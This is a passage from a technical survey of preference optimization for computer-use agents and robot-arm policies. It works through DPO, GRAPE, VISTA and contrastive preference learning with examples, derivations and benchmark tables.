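### One pixel apart

UI-TARS writes coordinates relative to the screen size. For simplicity, suppose the screen is 1,000 pixels wide, horizontal coordinates run from 0 to 999, and each digit is one token. A Save button covers horizontal positions 480 to 520, a Delete button begins at 521, and every click has the same vertical coordinate.

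| Two clicks | Distance | Digits that differ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 499 and 500 | 1 pixel | 3 | Both press Save |
| 520 and 521 | 1 pixel | 1 | Save and Delete |
| 500 and 521 | 21 pixels | 2 | Save and Delete |

Robot commands written as numbers have the same problem that similar digits don't always mean nearby values, but clicks also have sharp boundaries where moving one pixel can change what the click does. Typed text has such boundaries too, since "draft1.txt" and "draft7.txt" differ by one character and name different files.

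The choice of correction affects what DPO can learn. Suppose the reference policy clicks at 500 half the time and between 520 and 529 the other half. After the digits 5 and 2, it writes 0 with probability 0.1, 1 with probability 0.4, and a higher digit with probability 0.5. Of these clicks, only those at 500 and 520 hit Save, so the policy presses it 55% of the time. An annotator corrects a click at 521 to 520. If the same thought precedes both clicks, the first two digits cancel in the DPO margin, and the whole margin comes from the last digit.

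Training might cut the probability of the final 1 from 0.4 to 0.04 and move the rest to higher digits. The margin then rises by $\log 10 = 2.3$, but the agent still presses Save 55% of the time, because positions 522 to 529 are also on the Delete button. Even if all the probability of the final 1 moved to the digit 0, the agent would press Save only 75% of the time.

Now suppose the annotator corrects 521 to 500, the middle of the button. The two clicks first differ at the second digit, where the reference gives 0 and 2 equal probability. Reaching the same margin of 2.3 now shifts the odds between those digits by a factor of 10, and the agent presses Save 92% of the time. A real network would also change its other predictions, but the example suggests placing corrections near the centre of a button. UI-TARS learned to locate elements from their centre points, so its reference should already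 favour those positions.

Training on pairs like 499 and 500 isn't useful, whichever click is labeled as preferred. Benchmarks for locating screen elements usually accept any click inside the target's boundary, whereas DPO treats each coordinate string as a separate answer. It can raise the probability of the annotated pixel from 0.05 to 0.20 by lowering the probability of other pixels on the same button. The log-ratio is then $\log 4 = 1.39$, although the agent presses the button as often as before. Developers who know the element boundaries can remove pairs in which both clicks land on the same element.

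Precision matters most for small targets. Qin and colleagues give the example of a 10 by 10 pixel icon on a screen 1,920 pixels wide. The icon would be only about five steps wide on a 1,000-step scale.

### An error and its correction

UI-TARS produced its own mistakes by attempting tasks on hundreds of virtual computers. Annotators then made two kinds of preference pair from them.

To make an error-correction pair, the annotator finds the step where the agent went wrong and writes a better thought and action for it. For example, if the agent should bookmark a web page but clicks the button that closes it, that click is the dispreferred action and a click on the bookmark button is the preferred one.

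A post-reflection pair starts one step later, after the page has closed. The annotator writes a thought that acknowledges the mistake and an action that begins to repair it, such as reopening the page. The dispreferred item is what the agent did next. Demonstrations by careful people rarely include mistakes that need repair, so an agent trained to imitate them may keep clicking a button that does not respond.

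The two items in a UI-TARS pair share their entire history and differ only in the last step, although *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes them as successful and failed trajectories. The pairs therefore meet DPO's requirement of a shared start exactly, without a saved game or a search for matching situations. Each label also applies to a single step, whereas Preference Goal Tuning spread one label over a long attempt in Minecraft.

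Supervised fine-tuning first trained the agent on only the corrected steps. DPO then trained it on both the corrected and erroneous steps, with the supervised model as the reference. The standard DPO loss compares the corrected action with the erroneous one, given the instruction and history $s$. The paper's definition of $s$ omits the current screenshot, presumably by oversight, since the agent could not aim a click without it.

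### Does the thought count?

The DPO loss formula in the UI-TARS paper contains only actions, but annotators corrected thoughts as well. The paper does not make clear whether "action" in the formula covers both, so DPO may train the model on thoughts and actions or on actions alone.

If the likelihood covers the whole response, with thought $t$ and action $a$, then

$$\log \pi(t, a \mid s) = \log \pi(t \mid s) + \log \pi(a \mid s, t).$$

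This is ordinary DPO on text, so its derivation holds. But the thought is usually much longer than the click. If each thought has 60 tokens, and tuning raises the log-probability of every token in the preferred thought by 0.05 and lowers that of every token in the other by the same amount, the thoughts add 6 to the margin. Raising the probability of the right click from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.59. Since annotators wrote one thought and the agent wrote the other, the policy could reduce much of the loss by imitating the annotators' style.

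Counting only the action tokens removes that shortcut but creates a worse problem. The click on the close button follows a thought that calls for it, so making the click less likely after that thought trains the agent to act against its own reasoning. The mistaken thought remains as likely as before. The two actions also follow different thoughts, so they no longer share a context and the normalizer doesn't cancel.

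The supervised stage computed its loss on the corrected thought and action together, which makes it more plausible that DPO also used the whole response. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on a later agent, states a related choice in reinforcement learning. It uses one likelihood ratio for the complete response, on the grounds that reasoning and action are coupled and correctness depends on both.

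### Scores with and without DPO

OSWorld tests agents on 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications. A script checks the final result, so the score measures completed tasks instead of agreement with a recorded click. Qin and colleagues averaged scores over three runs.

| Model | Step limit | Supervised only | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 15 | 17.7% | 18.7% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 15 | 18.8% | 22.7% |
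| UI-TARS-72B | 50 | Not reported | 24.6% |

DPO raised the 72B model's score by 3.9 points, or about 14 tasks. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points if every task had the same chance of success, and it is smaller in practice because tasks differ in difficulty. The 72B model's gain is therefore probably real, but the 7B model's 1-point gain could easily be chance. These estimates don't include variation between training runs.

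The headline score of 24.6% reflects both DPO and a larger step limit, so it doesn't isolate DPO's effect. Even without DPO, the supervised UI-TARS models scored higher than their main rival at the time, Anthropic's computer-use agent, which reached 14.9% with 15 steps.

Qin and colleagues credit the improvement to learning from negative examples. Their comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the DPO model also had an extra stage of training on corrections. A fair control would get the same amount of extra training, but on the corrected steps alone. Zhao and colleagues made roughly that comparison in Minecraft and DPO performed better, which somewhat supports the explanation.

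The paper also reports DPO results only for OSWorld, at two model sizes, and says that this benchmark benefited most from DPO. For every other benchmark it gives the supervised model's score, so DPO may have helped less there, had no effect, or made results worse.

### UI-TARS-2 and the move to online reinforcement learning

Eight months later, *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) described a training process that combines supervised training with PPO on fresh attempts and has no DPO stage. ByteDance's developers did not explain why they left DPO out, but they criticized the data it had relied on. They argued that correcting recorded attempts is "fundamentally offline and inefficient" because it exposes a weakness only after the task has failed.

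UI-TARS-2 instead collects corrections during the attempt. At each step, the agent proposes thoughts and actions, the annotator accepts one or writes a better one, and the attempt continues from the result. The data therefore comes from situations that the current agent helps create, and the developers regularly replace the agent so that its newest weaknesses show up. A rejected proposal and the annotator's correction would make a good DPO pair, so the criticism concerns stale data more than DPO's loss function.

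PPO also needs a reward. For browser games, scripts read the score from the running program. For questions that require browsing, a language model compares the agent's answer with the known answer. On open-ended web tasks, UI-TARS-2 itself judges success from the text history and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts labelled by people, its F1 score, which reflects both missed successes and false ones, was 83.8. It accepted failed attempts fairly often, but training still improved the agent. The developers suggest that many steps in a wrongly accepted attempt are correct, so it is right to reward them.

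| Benchmark | Supervised only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| 15 browser games, relative to people | 44.3% | 59.8% |

Most of the non-game training tasks ran in a browser, so the gains on desktop and phone tasks show some transfer. But the 4.5-point gain on OSWorld is close to the 3.9 points that DPO added to the first 72B model, and the starting points, models and data all differ, so the results don't show that PPO is better than DPO. The supervised baseline had also learned from successful attempts by earlier versions trained with reinforcement learning, so the table probably understates what reinforcement learning contributed overall.

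The report's PPO objective limits how far each update can move from the previous policy, but has no KL penalty towards a fixed reference. The policy's output often became more random during training on web tasks and games, so the agent did not settle on a single way of working. To combine skills, the developers trained separate specialists from the same supervised model and averaged their weights. This avoids some of the forgetting that VPT's KL penalty was meant to prevent, because no specialist has to learn the other domains' tasks.

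The cost is infrastructure. The training platform includes several thousand virtual machines, while DPO on recorded pairs needs none once the annotators have finished.

Much stronger general-purpose models have appeared since September 2025, so neither 24.6% nor 47.5% is representative of the best computer-use agents in October 2026. The comparisons between checkpoints are still useful evidence about training methods.

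### Game-TARS goes back to small movements

*Game-TARS* (2025), also from ByteDance, replaced screen coordinates with relative mouse movements and key presses every 50 to 100 milliseconds. Its developers wanted one action format for every game and application. Screen coordinates worked better in Minecraft when training data was scarce, but the lower-level format made it easier to combine recordings from many games.

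The format also brought back a problem of fast control. More than 90% of recorded actions repeated the previous one, so a model could predict most of them by copying. VPT's developers deleted idle frames, but the Game-TARS team objected that waiting is sometimes correct. They kept all the frames and instead halved an action's weight in the loss each time it repeated. Overall prediction accuracy fell from 59% to 47%, but accuracy on non-repeated actions rose from 12% to 39%, and success in Minecraft combat rose from 14.5% to 22.2%.

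Trajectory-level DPO would face the same imbalance. If a player holds the forward key for 100 steps and then turns, the key press contributes 100 terms to the log-ratio and the start of the turn contributes one. Game-TARS's weights, which were used only for imitation, would make those 100 terms count as about two. But the weighted sum would no longer be the trajectory's log-ratio, so DPO's derivation would not apply.

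They did not use DPO or online reinforcement learning after pretraining either. At steps where the model failed to predict the human action, they sampled new thoughts and kept those that led to the right action. They discarded the other thoughts, which could have served as the dispreferred halves of preference pairs.

### Step-level training in 2026

Xiaomi's agent shows how developers can keep UI-TARS's focus on single steps without DPO. According to *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, the policy writes several responses to the same screen, and a series of checks gives each one a reward $R_i$. Training then uses

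$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

to decide which responses to make more likely. If two of four responses earn 1 and two earn 0, the values are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Bad responses therefore push the policy away, as in DPO, but they come from the current policy instead of an older recording. A check that asks whether a click lands on the right element would also give positions 499 and 500 the same reward, which a comparison of coordinate strings cannot do.

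This approach needs a correct answer to check against. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* still uses preference optimization, for a case where users want different things. One person may accept extra steps on a phone to protect their privacy, while another prefers the shortest route. Both routes can complete the task, so the agent could not choose between them based on task success alone.

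## Robot arms with binned actions: GRAPE and later work

UI-TARS learned from pairs of responses to the same screen. But two attempts with a robot arm rarely share a scene beyond the first movement, because the gripper and the objects soon end up in different places. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared whole attempts. It tuned OpenVLA, which represents each action as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins. It also tried DPO on single steps.

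### From five attempts to one pair

After supervised tuning on demonstrations, the policy attempts each task five times. A score ranks the attempts, and the best and worst form a preference pair. The general algorithm pairs each of the top $m$ attempts with each of the bottom $m$, but the experiments used $m = 1$. On the real robot, 15 tasks produced 75 attempts, and training used 30 of them as 15 pairs.

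The loss is the trajectory version of DPO, which Zhang and colleagues call trajectory-wise preference optimization. It sums the log-ratios over the steps of each trajectory, and each step's log-ratio is a sum over seven action tokens. The paper omits the environment's probabilities from a trajectory's likelihood, which doesn't change the loss because they cancel in the margin.

The published training settings are one pass through the data with a batch size of 16, which would be a single update on the 15 real-robot pairs. The batch size was probably measured in time steps instead of pairs, or training ran longer than described.

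### What the score rewards

The score of an attempt $\tau$ is

$$0.01 \log \pi(\tau) + 0.01\, R_{\text{ext}}(\tau) + 2\, I(\tau), \qquad R_{\text{ext}}(\tau) = \prod_i e^{-C_i}.$$

$I$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $\log \pi(\tau)$ is the policy's log-likelihood of the actions it took. The costs $C_i$ measure how well each stage went. A vision-language model splits a task such as putting a grape in a bowl into grasping, moving and dropping, and GPT-4o writes a cost function for each stage, such as the distance between the gripper and the grape. Zhang and colleagues multiply exponentials instead of adding costs to make problems in an early stage count against the later ones. But the product equals $e^{-\sum_i C_i}$, which depends only on the total cost and not on the stage where it arose.

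The log-likelihood term favours short attempts and familiar ones. Every token has a probability below 1, so every extra step lowers the sum. The invented attempts below show the effect with $R_{\text{ext}}$ left out.

| Attempt | Steps | Average log-likelihood per action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick success | 60 | −2 | 0.8 |
| Slower success | 100 | −2 | 0 |
| Slower success with unusual movements | 100 | −3 | −1 |
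| Short failure with familiar movements | 60 | −1 | −0.6 |

The failure outranks one of the successes. This may be rare in practice, because a failing robot often keeps trying until time runs out, which makes the failure the longer attempt. The bias toward familiar movements is harder to avoid. If the score were a Bradley–Terry reward, the ideal tuned policy would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)^{1 + 0.01/\beta}$ times a factor for success and stage costs. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 1.1, so tuning would make already likely movements more likely, even where they have no effect on the task. However, DPO's coverage assumptions are safest for preferred attempts that are likely under the reference policy.

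Zhang and colleagues chose the weights so that the three terms would contribute about equally, but in the printed formula they don't. All the example cost functions return zero or more, so $R_{\text{ext}}$ is at most 1 and adds at most 0.01 to the score, the same amount as a one-nat difference in the log-likelihood of an entire attempt. Yet removing the stage costs lowered success in simulation by more than 6 points, so the experiments may have scaled the terms differently from the formula.

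### Results on the robot and in simulation

The real-robot test covered 30 tasks with ten trials each, for 300 trials per model. Only four of the tasks were of the kind seen in training.

| Tasks | Trials | Supervised only | Step-wise DPO | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 40 | 45.0% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| New backgrounds or distracting objects | 80 | 35.0% | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| New objects to pick up | 40 | 25.0% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
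| Pressing, knocking down, folding | 70 | 24.3% | 30.0% | 35.7% |
| Reworded instructions | 40 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| "Left" and "right" | 30 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| All | 300 | 32.3% | 39.3% | 50.3% |

GRAPE beats step-wise DPO by 11 points, with a standard error of about 4 points if the trials are independent, so chance in the evaluation alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Step-wise DPO's 7-point gain over supervised tuning is less certain.

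The paper's abstract gives larger numbers because it uses relative gains. The 51.79% improvement it reports for GRAPE on tasks like those in training is the average of a 50% relative gain on the robot, from 45% to 67.5%, and a 53.57% relative gain in simulation, from 28% to 43%. In percentage points, the gains are 22.5 and 15. On LIBERO, the relative gain over supervised tuning was only 7.36%, or between 5 and 6 points if the baseline was close to OpenVLA's published average of 76.5%.

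Simpler-Env, which simulates real robot setups, gives a more detailed picture because Zhang and colleagues also varied how they chose the pairs there.

| Training | Average success in Simpler-Env |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 29.54% |
| Step-wise DPO | 33.73% |
| Trajectory-wise, score without the success term | 34.36% |
| Trajectory-wise, random success against random failure | 34.63% |
| Trajectory-wise, score without stage costs | 36.83% |
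| Trajectory-wise, score without log-likelihood | 38.56% |
| Trajectory-wise, full score (GRAPE) | 43.11% |

### Were the two kinds of DPO trained alike?

Zhang and colleagues describe the step-wise baseline in one sentence, as DPO on preferences defined at each step. They do not state where those preferences came from, how many pairs they used or how many rounds of training the baseline received. The source of the pairs is puzzling because pairing two attempts by time step would compare a grasp in one scene with a grasp in another, without the shared start that DPO needs.

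GRAPE already led in simulation after its first round, at 43.11%. Two more rounds of new attempts raised this only to 44.77% and then 44.92%.

Pair selection might explain most of GRAPE's gain over step-wise DPO. When the preferred attempt was a random success and the dispreferred one a random failure, the trajectory-wise loss reached 34.63%, less than a point above step-wise DPO. Ranking attempts by the full score added the other 8.5 points. If the step-wise baseline didn't use the same ranking, the comparison is better evidence about which attempts to pair than about whether to sum over steps. Running both losses on the same ranked attempts would isolate the effect of the loss.

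### Preferences about how the robot moves

Most of the evidence from Minecraft was about whether an attempt succeeded or failed. GRAPE also tested preferences about how the robot attempted a task, by changing the cost functions to penalize collisions or long paths.

| Version | Collision rate, robot / simulation | Average steps, robot / simulation | Success, robot / simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
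| Supervised only | 53.3% / 66.5% | 142 / 73 | 34.6% / 27.5% |
| Task completion | 38.6% / 59.5% | 132 / 70 | 58.5% / 42.5% |
| Safety | 29.8% / 46.0% | 146 / 74 | 54.3% / 37.0% |
| Efficiency | 58.5% / 57.5% | 126 / 65 | 51.7% / 38.5% |

Each version did best on the measure it was tuned for. The safety version also took slightly more steps than the supervised policy, and the efficiency version collided more often on the real robot. Both are plausible side effects of the tuning goals. The task-completion version also reduced collisions, so part of the safety version's reduction comes from general competence. Comparing these two versions is a fairer test of the safety preference. The safety version's collision rate was 8.8 points lower on the robot and 13.5 points lower in simulation, but its success rate was also 4 to 6 points lower.

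### When the same actions can succeed or fail

GRAPE's derivation treats a robot's attempt at a task like a text response. For text, the ideal policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward, and a model can produce that distribution because it chooses every token. A robot chooses its actions but not everything that happens as a result. Suppose a cup slips from the gripper half the time, whatever the arm does. Reweighting attempts by success would make the cup slip less than half the time, which no choice of actions can achieve.

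The correct formula uses $V^*(s)$, the best penalized reward the robot can expect from state $s$. At each step, $\beta$ times the ideal policy's log-ratio equals the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Define the luck at step $t$ as $\ell_t = V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t]$, which is positive when things turn out better than expected. Then

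$$\begin{aligned}
\beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} &= \sum_t \big(r_t + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t] - V^*(s_t)\big) \\
&= \sum_t \big(r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)\big) - \sum_t \ell_t \\
&= R(\tau) - V^*(s_0) - \sum_t \ell_t.
\end{aligned}$$

In the last step, the final value is zero because no reward can be earned after the attempt ends. $R(\tau)$ is the attempt's total reward. When both attempts in a pair start from the same state, $V^*(s_0)$ cancels and the luck terms $\ell_t$ remain. If every action has a fixed outcome, all the $\ell_t$ are zero and GRAPE's loss is exact. Otherwise, the loss counts luck as part of the actions' effect.

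Suppose a robot arm can grasp a cup from the front or the side, each grasp works half the time, and success earns a reward of 1. In one pair of trials, the front grasp succeeds and the side grasp fails. Both grasps have an expected reward of 0.5, so the difference of 1 between their rewards is entirely due to luck, which added 0.5 to the front grasp's reward and took 0.5 from the side grasp's. The correct margin is therefore zero, but GRAPE's loss pushes the policy towards the front grasp.

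Using many pairs would average out these errors. If the front grasp works 80% of the time and the side grasp 60%, the front grasp is labelled better in 73% of the pairs where exactly one succeeds, so most labels are right. With only one pair per task, the errors remain. If all 15 of GRAPE's real-robot tasks involved this choice, about four of the pairs would train the policy to prefer the worse grasp.

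The problem is probably small in simulators, where the same state and actions usually lead to the same result. It should be larger on a real arm, where friction and contact vary. OpenVLA also receives only one camera image at a time, so anything hidden from that camera has the same effect as luck. Contrastive preference learning avoids the luck term by assuming that raters judge decisions instead of results.

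### Comparing stages instead of attempts

Even when luck plays no part in the outcome, one label for a whole attempt doesn't identify which movement mattered. In *STARE-VLA*, Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a bigger problem for robots than for text, because a robot has to reach before it can grasp, and some stages are much harder than others. They split an attempt into reaching, grasping, transporting and placing, using rules such as whether the gripper touches the object or has lifted it above a set height. They then compare two attempts at a stage only if the robot completed the stage before. As a result, training no longer makes a successful grasp less likely when the placement after it fails.

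The two attempts still enter the stage from somewhat different positions, so the shared start is approximate, as with the matched segments in HiSTEVE. The rules also need the positions of the gripper and the objects, which a simulator supplies but a real robot has to estimate. The reported success rates of 98.0% on Simpler-Env and 96.4% on another simulator, ManiSkill3, were measured after a further stage of reinforcement learning with PPO, so they don't isolate the effect of the stage-level preferences.

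Their trajectory-wise loss also differs from GRAPE's, since it divides each sum of log-ratios by the attempt's length. This keeps long attempts from producing huge margins, but it changes the objective. For two attempts of 100 steps, a $\beta$ of 0.1 on the averages equals a $\beta$ of 0.001 on the sums, which permits far more drift from the reference. If a success takes 70 steps and a failure 140, each step of the success also counts twice as much as each step of the failure. DPO's derivation doesn't cover this averaged loss, just as it doesn't cover Game-TARS's weights.

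### VISTA: pairs without any attempts

GRAPE has to run the robot to collect its preference pairs. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, built pairs from existing demonstrations instead. Their method, VISTA, addresses policies whose actions depend too little on the camera image. They measured this dependence as the KL divergence between a policy's action probabilities for the original image and for a heavily noised copy. Across 100 attempts by OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, one of the LIBERO benchmark's four task suites, the divergence was larger in successful attempts than in failed ones.

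Each pair starts with a point tracker, which finds how parts of the scene move over the next few frames of a demonstration. Up to 16 of these tracks are drawn on the current image, and the instruction asks the policy to follow them. The preferred item is the recorded chunk of eight actions, or 56 tokens. The dispreferred item is a chunk from another example in the same training batch. Both are paired with the same image and instruction, as DPO requires, and the two motions usually differ a great deal.

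The choice of dispreferred chunks determines what DPO learns. Let $p(a \mid o)$ be how often chunk $a$ accompanies image $o$ in the data, and $p(a)$ how often it occurs overall. A perfect fit to these pairs gives

$$\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o) \left(\frac{p(a \mid o)}{p(a)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Tuning therefore favours actions that are more common after this image than in general. Suppose closing the gripper and moving forward each follow a certain image 20% of the time, but closing makes up 2% of all actions in the data and moving forward makes up 20%. At VISTA's $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds of closing against moving forward would grow by a factor of $10^{10}$. This is a form of guidance, since the guided policies described earlier also divide by the probability of an action without the observation. It should strengthen the influence of the image, but at full strength it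 would almost eliminate common actions that are correct.

VISTA's DPO-tuned policy relies on tracks of future movement, which aren't available when the robot is working. Chen and colleagues therefore follow DPO with supervised tuning on ordinary images and deploy the resulting policy. An added loss keeps the new policy's internal features close to those of the DPO-tuned one. This stage probably also corrects the policy if DPO changed it too much.

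| Benchmark | Before | With VISTA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, replanning after 4 of 8 actions | 76.3% | 79.4% |
| LIBERO, executing all 8 actions | 70.5% | 73.5% |
| CALVIN, binned actions | 3.31 tasks | 3.34 tasks |
| CALVIN, continuous actions | 3.87 tasks | 4.02 tasks |

CALVIN gives a simulated robot five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes. The LIBERO averages cover 2,000 attempts each, so a gain of 3 points is about twice its standard error. But on LIBERO's long tasks, VISTA lowered success from 52.8% to 49.4% when the robot executed all eight actions before looking again.

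VISTA's LIBERO policy also received at least 80,000 more training steps than the baseline, so longer training could explain some of the gain. But training the continuous CALVIN baseline for twice as long did not help it. Supervised training on a mixture of ordinary and track-following examples also did worse than DPO followed by supervised tuning, which did worse than the full method. The preference loss therefore seems to add something that the tracks alone do not.

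The continuous version of OpenVLA outputs a single chunk and has no probabilities for DPO to use. Chen and colleagues ran DPO on the binned version and transferred its features to the continuous one, which then did better on the benchmark. This suggests a way for policies without likelihoods to benefit from DPO. But the DPO margin doesn't directly measure the arm's movements, because the policy that controls the arm was not itself trained with DPO.

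### Weaker and negative results

Two studies found that DPO did poorly on OpenVLA. In *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025), whose method learns from human interventions that correct the robot, DPO lowered average success from 40.5% to 37.0%. Of the four rates in that average, one rose from 44% to 52%, one stayed at 46%, and two fell, from 44% to 28% and from 28% to 22%. DPO was the weakest of the preference methods compared, and the trajectory-wise loss was unstable. Likelihood displacement could cause such drops in success, but it can't be identified from success rates alone.

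In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used GRAPE's loss to train OpenVLA on a simulated pick-and-place task and compared it with PPO. PPO did better, and DPO struggled to learn. They suggest this is because rewards for only a few milestones make it hard to tell attempts apart, and because the recorded attempts stop resembling what the tuned policy does. They also note that pairs of attempts from the same initial state are hard to obtain in robotics.

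This comparison left out GRAPE's stage costs and log-likelihood term, so it did not test the whole method. GRAPE's own results suggest that such omissions matter, because with pairs chosen by success alone it gained 5 points over supervised tuning instead of nearly 14. PPO had no richer reward than DPO here, but it collected fresh attempts throughout training and learned to estimate the value of each state. Such an estimate helps separate a good action from a good outcome, which the trajectory-wise loss cannot do. PPO took about 42 hours on one graphics card, in a simulator that could supply as many attempts as it needed.

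*CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026) reports the largest recent gain from DPO on OpenVLA's tokens, though the result calls for caution. It made about 200 pairs of action chunks for each LIBERO suite by adding noise to the policy's actions, then ran DPO with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

| LIBERO suite | OpenVLA as published | Liu's supervised baseline | After DPO |
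|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.7% | 72% | 74.7% |
| Object | 88.4% | 56% | 76.0% |
| Goal | 79.2% | 70% | 78.0% |
| Long | 53.7% | 53% | 64.0% |
| Average | 76.5% | 62.75% | 73.2% |

The average rose by 10.4 points but stayed below the published result for OpenVLA without preference tuning. Liu attributes the weak baseline to sampling actions at a temperature of 1, which makes the robot's movements more random than in the published setup. If the noisier chunks were the dispreferred ones, DPO may mainly have taught the policy to act less randomly, which a lower temperature would do without training. Testing the untuned policy at a lower temperature would show how much of the gain is possible without training. On the long tasks, however, DPO's 64% is well above both Liu's baseline and the published result.

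The baseline was measured on only 50 attempts per suite. On the Object suite, DPO scored 38 out of 50 with each of three random seeds, which the paper presents as evidence against luck. But the seeds changed only the test conditions, so the matching scores don't show that a second training run would do as well. With ordinary LoRA, a single trained model scored 62% on this suite with one seed and averaged 75% with two others.

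## Contrastive preference learning: continuous actions with a known density

OpenVLA chooses among bins, but many smaller robot policies output continuous actions as a Gaussian, with a mean and a spread for each direction of movement. This gives every action an exact probability density, which is enough to compute a loss like DPO's. Hejna and colleagues tuned such policies with contrastive preference learning (CPL), which resembles DPO but makes a different assumption about how people compare two attempts.

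### Judging decisions instead of rewards

DPO and RLHF usually assume that raters judge each clip by its total reward. This assumption works badly when rewards are rare. If the only reward is for reaching a door, two clips that end before the player reaches it both earn zero. The model then predicts that raters are equally likely to prefer either clip, even when one player walks towards the door and the other walks away from it.

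CPL assumes that raters compare regret, which is how much a player lost by not acting optimally. Let $V^*(s)$ be the future reward that the best policy expects from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the future reward if the player first takes action $a$ and then follows the best policy. The advantage $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ measures how good the action was compared with what was possible. The chance that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

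$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s^2_t, a^2_t)\Big),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, gives later steps less weight.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the player reaches the door. The first player starts 10 steps away and walks straight towards the door for four steps. The second starts 3 steps away, takes one step towards the door and then three steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −4, and the second player finishes closer to the door, 5 steps away instead of 6. The first player's regret is 0 because every step was towards the door. The second player's regret is 6 because each of the three steps away from the door loses two points, one for taking it and one for undoing it. The model therefore gives the first clip a 99.8% chance of being preferred.

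The second player gets no credit for starting near the door, because subtracting $V^*(s)$ removes the value of the starting position. The two clips therefore don't need to start from the same position. Luck doesn't affect the comparison either, because the rater judges a grasp by its expected result. CPL therefore doesn't need the fixed outcomes that GRAPE's derivation assumes. But it makes the raters' job harder, because they have to know roughly what good play would have achieved from each position.

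### From advantages to log-probabilities

Learning $A^*$ directly is difficult, so Hejna and colleagues replace it with something a policy already provides. They assume that the best policy maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

A known result in maximum-entropy control gives $\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, or equivalently

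$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

Substituting the trainable policy for $\pi^*$ turns the preference model into a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a^w_t \mid s^w_t) - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a^l_t \mid s^l_t)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $w$ marks the preferred clip and $l$ the dispreferred one. This loss provably recovers the best policy given unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the regret model.

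CPL's loss contains log-probabilities where DPO's contains log-ratios, because CPL uses an entropy bonus, which is a KL penalty towards uniformly random actions. If the KL penalty is towards a cloned policy instead, each $\log \pi_\theta$ becomes $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This version is exactly DPO when clips are one step long and start in the same state. With longer clips and $\gamma = 1$, it matches the trajectory version of DPO except in its assumption about raters.

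*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the regret model to text, using log-ratios to a reference policy. It argues that regret is useful even when outcomes are fixed, because it supports feedback on intermediate reasoning steps.

### Keeping the policy near the data

Basic CPL has no reference policy, and like DPO it can't rule out actions that are missing from the comparisons. In an example from Hejna and colleagues, raters compare only two of three possible actions and prefer each equally often. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 then fit the labels equally well.

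The paper's solution is to multiply the dispreferred clip's sum by a bias factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Raising both log-probabilities by the same amount then lowers the loss, so training favours actions that occur in the data. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy above and 1.43 for the second. The bias factor works like DPO-Shift's. It also limits the joystick overshoot, so the mean stops at 0.54 when the rater prefers 0.52 to 0.50.

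For their main robot experiments, they fixed the Gaussian's variance and computed an action's log-probability as $-\lVert \mu_\theta(s) - a \rVert^2$, the negative squared distance between the policy's mean and the recorded action. With $\gamma = 1$, the value they used, the loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\alpha\Big[\lambda \sum_t \lVert \mu_\theta(s^l_t) - a^l_t \rVert^2 - \sum_t \lVert \mu_\theta(s^w_t) - a^w_t \rVert^2\Big]\Big).$$

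Training therefore moves the policy's predictions towards the preferred clip's actions and away from the dispreferred clip's actions.

This formula omits the constant in the Gaussian log-density, which matters because the bias $\lambda$ keeps constants from cancelling. With full log-densities, switching from millimetres to centimetres would multiply every density by 10 per action dimension, adding $\log 10 = 2.3$ to each log-density. In DPO this change cancels. In CPL with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and clips of 64 steps, it would add 7.4 per action dimension to the value inside $\sigma$. If that value was zero before the switch and the action has one dimension, the pair's gradient weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.0006. The squared distance has no such constant, though its size still depends on the units.

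### Six tasks with a simulated robot arm

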